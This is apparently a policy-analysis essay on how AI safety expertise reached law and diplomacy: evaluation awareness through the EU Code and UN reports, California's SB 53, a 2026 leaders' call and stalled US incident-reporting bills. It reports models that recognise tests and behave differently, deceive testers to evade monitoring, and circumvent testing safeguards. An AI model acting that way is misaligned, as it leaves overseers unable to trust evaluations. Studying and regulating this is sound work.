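Reputation also matters. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) examined 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations had cited between 2015 and 2023, and found that authors' previous citations in policy documents were a crucial factor in whether they would be cited again. In AI this favours people like Bengio, whose findings may spread partly because officials already know his name.

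Bornmann and colleagues propose a simple model of influence in which scientific assessments lead to policy briefs and plain-language summaries, these lead to government reports, and government reports lead to legislation. The model is easy to apply to a finding about AI.

### Following evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness suits this purpose because the idea is fairly new and easy to recognise in a text. In May 2025, Needham and colleagues published *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

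The idea then appeared in the following documents.

| Date | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Companies should consider whether a model can know that it is being evaluated, and should limit the risk that it deceives its testers |
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round controls or monitoring, if this raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it |
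| 3 February 2026 | Safety Report | Models now "distinguish between test settings and real-world deployment" more often than they used to |
| 1 July 2026 | UN panel's Preliminary Report | There is a growing "ability of leading AI systems to recognize testing environments" and produce misleading results |
| July 2026 | The Network's guidance | Testers should report it if a model remarks that it is being tested |

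The publication dates don't fit the proposed chain of influence. The Code of Practice came out almost seven months before the 2026 Safety Report and a year before the UN panel's report, so neither report can have been the source of the idea in the Code. Even Needham's paper may have come too late to influence the Code, since its chairs had published their third draft that March.

The idea more likely spread through the people involved. Bengio led the Code's group on technical safeguards and leads both assessments. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Needham's co-authors, is now on the EU panel. The 2026 Safety Report also lists him as an informal reviewer, along with Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU panel. A small group of specialists was working on both the science and the rules at about the same time. This fits Haas's account of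 experts who gain influence by taking up official roles, and a count of citations would miss most of that influence.

California's law covers a model that actively deceives its developer. It would probably not cover a model that merely behaves better when it notices a test, although this behaviour is what makes test results misleading.

After July 2026, the finding also spread beyond specialists. The intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk included evaluation awareness in a list of ten points from the UN panel's report and asked whether governments would act on the conclusions.

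So the concept of evaluation awareness has been adopted in a voluntary code and in guidance for testers. None of these texts settles what a regulator should do when a model passes a test it recognised as a test.

### California's expert report and SB 53

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and undergo outside audits, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. The same day, Newsom announced that the state would look for another approach with help from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment.

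Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, which would mainly have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. He rewrote it on 9 July, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

| The experts' report, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose more about how they manage risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework |
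| A reporting system should collect harmful events | Developers must report critical incidents to the state |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | It does, as the bill did before the final report |
| Outside experts should assess risks, with legal protection for their work | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but need not use any |

SB 53 is the best-documented case of expert influence on an AI law. Its opening findings refer to the working group. Wiener presented his July amendments as an answer to the group's recommendations, and Newsom's office described the final law similarly. Comparing versions of the bill also shows that the duties to publish a framework and report incidents were added only after the experts' report.

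However, both duties had already been in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, so Wiener did not get the ideas from the experts. Their report probably helped him bring back part of that bill in a form Newsom could sign, since Newsom had commissioned the advice himself. Without the report, California might well have passed some AI law in 2025, but Newsom would have found it harder to explain why he now accepted measures from a bill he had rejected.

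The international arrangements have a less direct link to policy. The California report drew on the first Safety Report, and the California report's two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, were in the writing group for the Safety Report's second edition. Cuéllar was one of that edition's informal reviewers. The Safety Report may therefore have had some influence on SB 53, but only through the California report, which American experts wrote for an American governor.

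### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on the most advanced AI models. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories included European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21.

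The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
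- UN member states should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

Much of this matches what the two scientific assessments describe, such as the shortage of independent testers and the gap between countries. But the leaders cited neither assessment, referring instead to warnings from scientists and executives and to recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and breaking into real systems. They also demanded mandatory tests without mentioning evaluation awareness, although Bengio and colleagues had told governments seven months earlier that it was making such tests less reliable. This omission suggests that the leaders probably didn't work closely from the Safety Report.

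Støre's own statements favour another explanation. Five days before the launch, he told a news agency that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he found warnings from the heads of the three biggest American AI companies thought-provoking, and said this was why he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response. On the day the interview appeared, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main AI companies to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

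Hughes's work on the IPCC suggests that governments that take part in an assessment should feel more ownership of its findings. If so, countries with a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel should have been more likely to sign the call. Ten of the 29 countries with a nominee had signed at its launch, compared with ten of the other 164 UN members. This is only weak evidence that taking part matters, because governments that care about AI are likely both to nominate someone and to sign, and neither Norway nor Finland had a nominee.

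The largest AI powers did not sign the call for frontier AI control. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing. All but the United States had nominees on the Safety Report's panel, so taking part in that assessment did not commit a country to signing the call. A missing signature did not always mean opposition. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. In November Britain agreed to work more closely with Norway on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

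When a Norwegian radio presenter questioned what an appeal changes, the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded the point but said governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they have while a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier, according to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that by October the Norwegian government was preparing a national strategy for AI safety.

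The main international follow-up so far is another declaration. On 9 November six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed the Paris Call, whose text is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Five of the six governments had signed in September, and France joined them. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Bengio signed for his organisation LawZero.

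The heads of government who signed the declaration promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test protocols, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. The Network's members have been slow to release this material. The signatories also recognised that the Network could help make test results easier to compare. The declaration is voluntary, though, and the American government, whose institute belongs to the Network, did not sign it.

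The wording of such texts can also differ between versions. In the Canadian version, participants agreed that results were urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification" to the list. A researcher checking whether years of expert work on verification had reached heads of government would therefore draw a different conclusion from each version.

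### Incident reporting in Washington

Good evidence can be available for years without leading to a law, as the US Congress shows. The AI Incident Database has been public since 2020. American officials commented on the OECD's common form for reporting incidents, which came out in February 2025. Federal legislators could also have copied the laws in two states that require some developers to report incidents.

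Even so, the bill for a voluntary federal programme on AI flaws has stalled. Lack of information is an unlikely reason, because the sponsors plainly knew the research: the bill distinguishes flaws from incidents and security from safety much as the specialists do. Congress passes few bills, the White House prefers voluntary measures, and supporters of AI legislation disagree over whether federal rules should replace state ones. Companies also have reasons to avoid a public record of their failures. Any of these could be enough to stop a bill, and the available public information doesn't show which one did.

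The research may have had an effect even though the bill stalled. The specialists' distinctions are now in a draft law that a later Congress could take up. Conceptual use can take years to show, so a study that ended in December 2026 would record the research as a failure.

### What separates the explanations

California and Congress had access to the same research and heard from many of the same companies, yet only California passed a law. This suggests that findings alone are not enough to change policy, and domestic politics explains more of the difference. Governor Newsom had vetoed one AI bill and had reason to want another he could accept. The state also needed freedom to act, which it kept in July 2025 when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation.

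Public alarm is a much more plausible explanation for the leaders' call than for SB 53. Støre began phoning his colleagues 20 months after the first full Safety Report came out, but within weeks of reports that AI models had broken into outside systems. Nothing on that scale preceded the California law. But alarm does not determine how governments respond. After the same incidents, the White House settled for a voluntary accord, while European leaders asked for mandatory tests.

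The effects of alarm and expertise are also hard to separate in this case, because the incidents happened during safety tests. Støre would have had much less to react to if the companies had not tested their models' hacking abilities and disclosed what went wrong. This monitoring changed policy, or at least what leaders were willing to sign. But the companies did most of the monitoring themselves, and the cross-border arrangements played little visible part.

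Lobbying best explains what is missing from the final texts. California's legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 shortly before they passed it, and technology companies had long opposed such audits. In September 2026, by contrast, heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so industry pressure may have helped to produce the leaders' call. Some of those executives may sincerely fear their own products and some may prefer rules that burden smaller rivals, but the text of the call would be the same in either case.

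The best evidence for deciding between these explanations would be successive drafts and officials' briefing notes. The case for expert influence is strongest for SB 53 because its drafts are public. For the leaders' call, someone would have to find out which documents Støre's and Stubb's advisers had in early September, and whether the Safety Report was among them.
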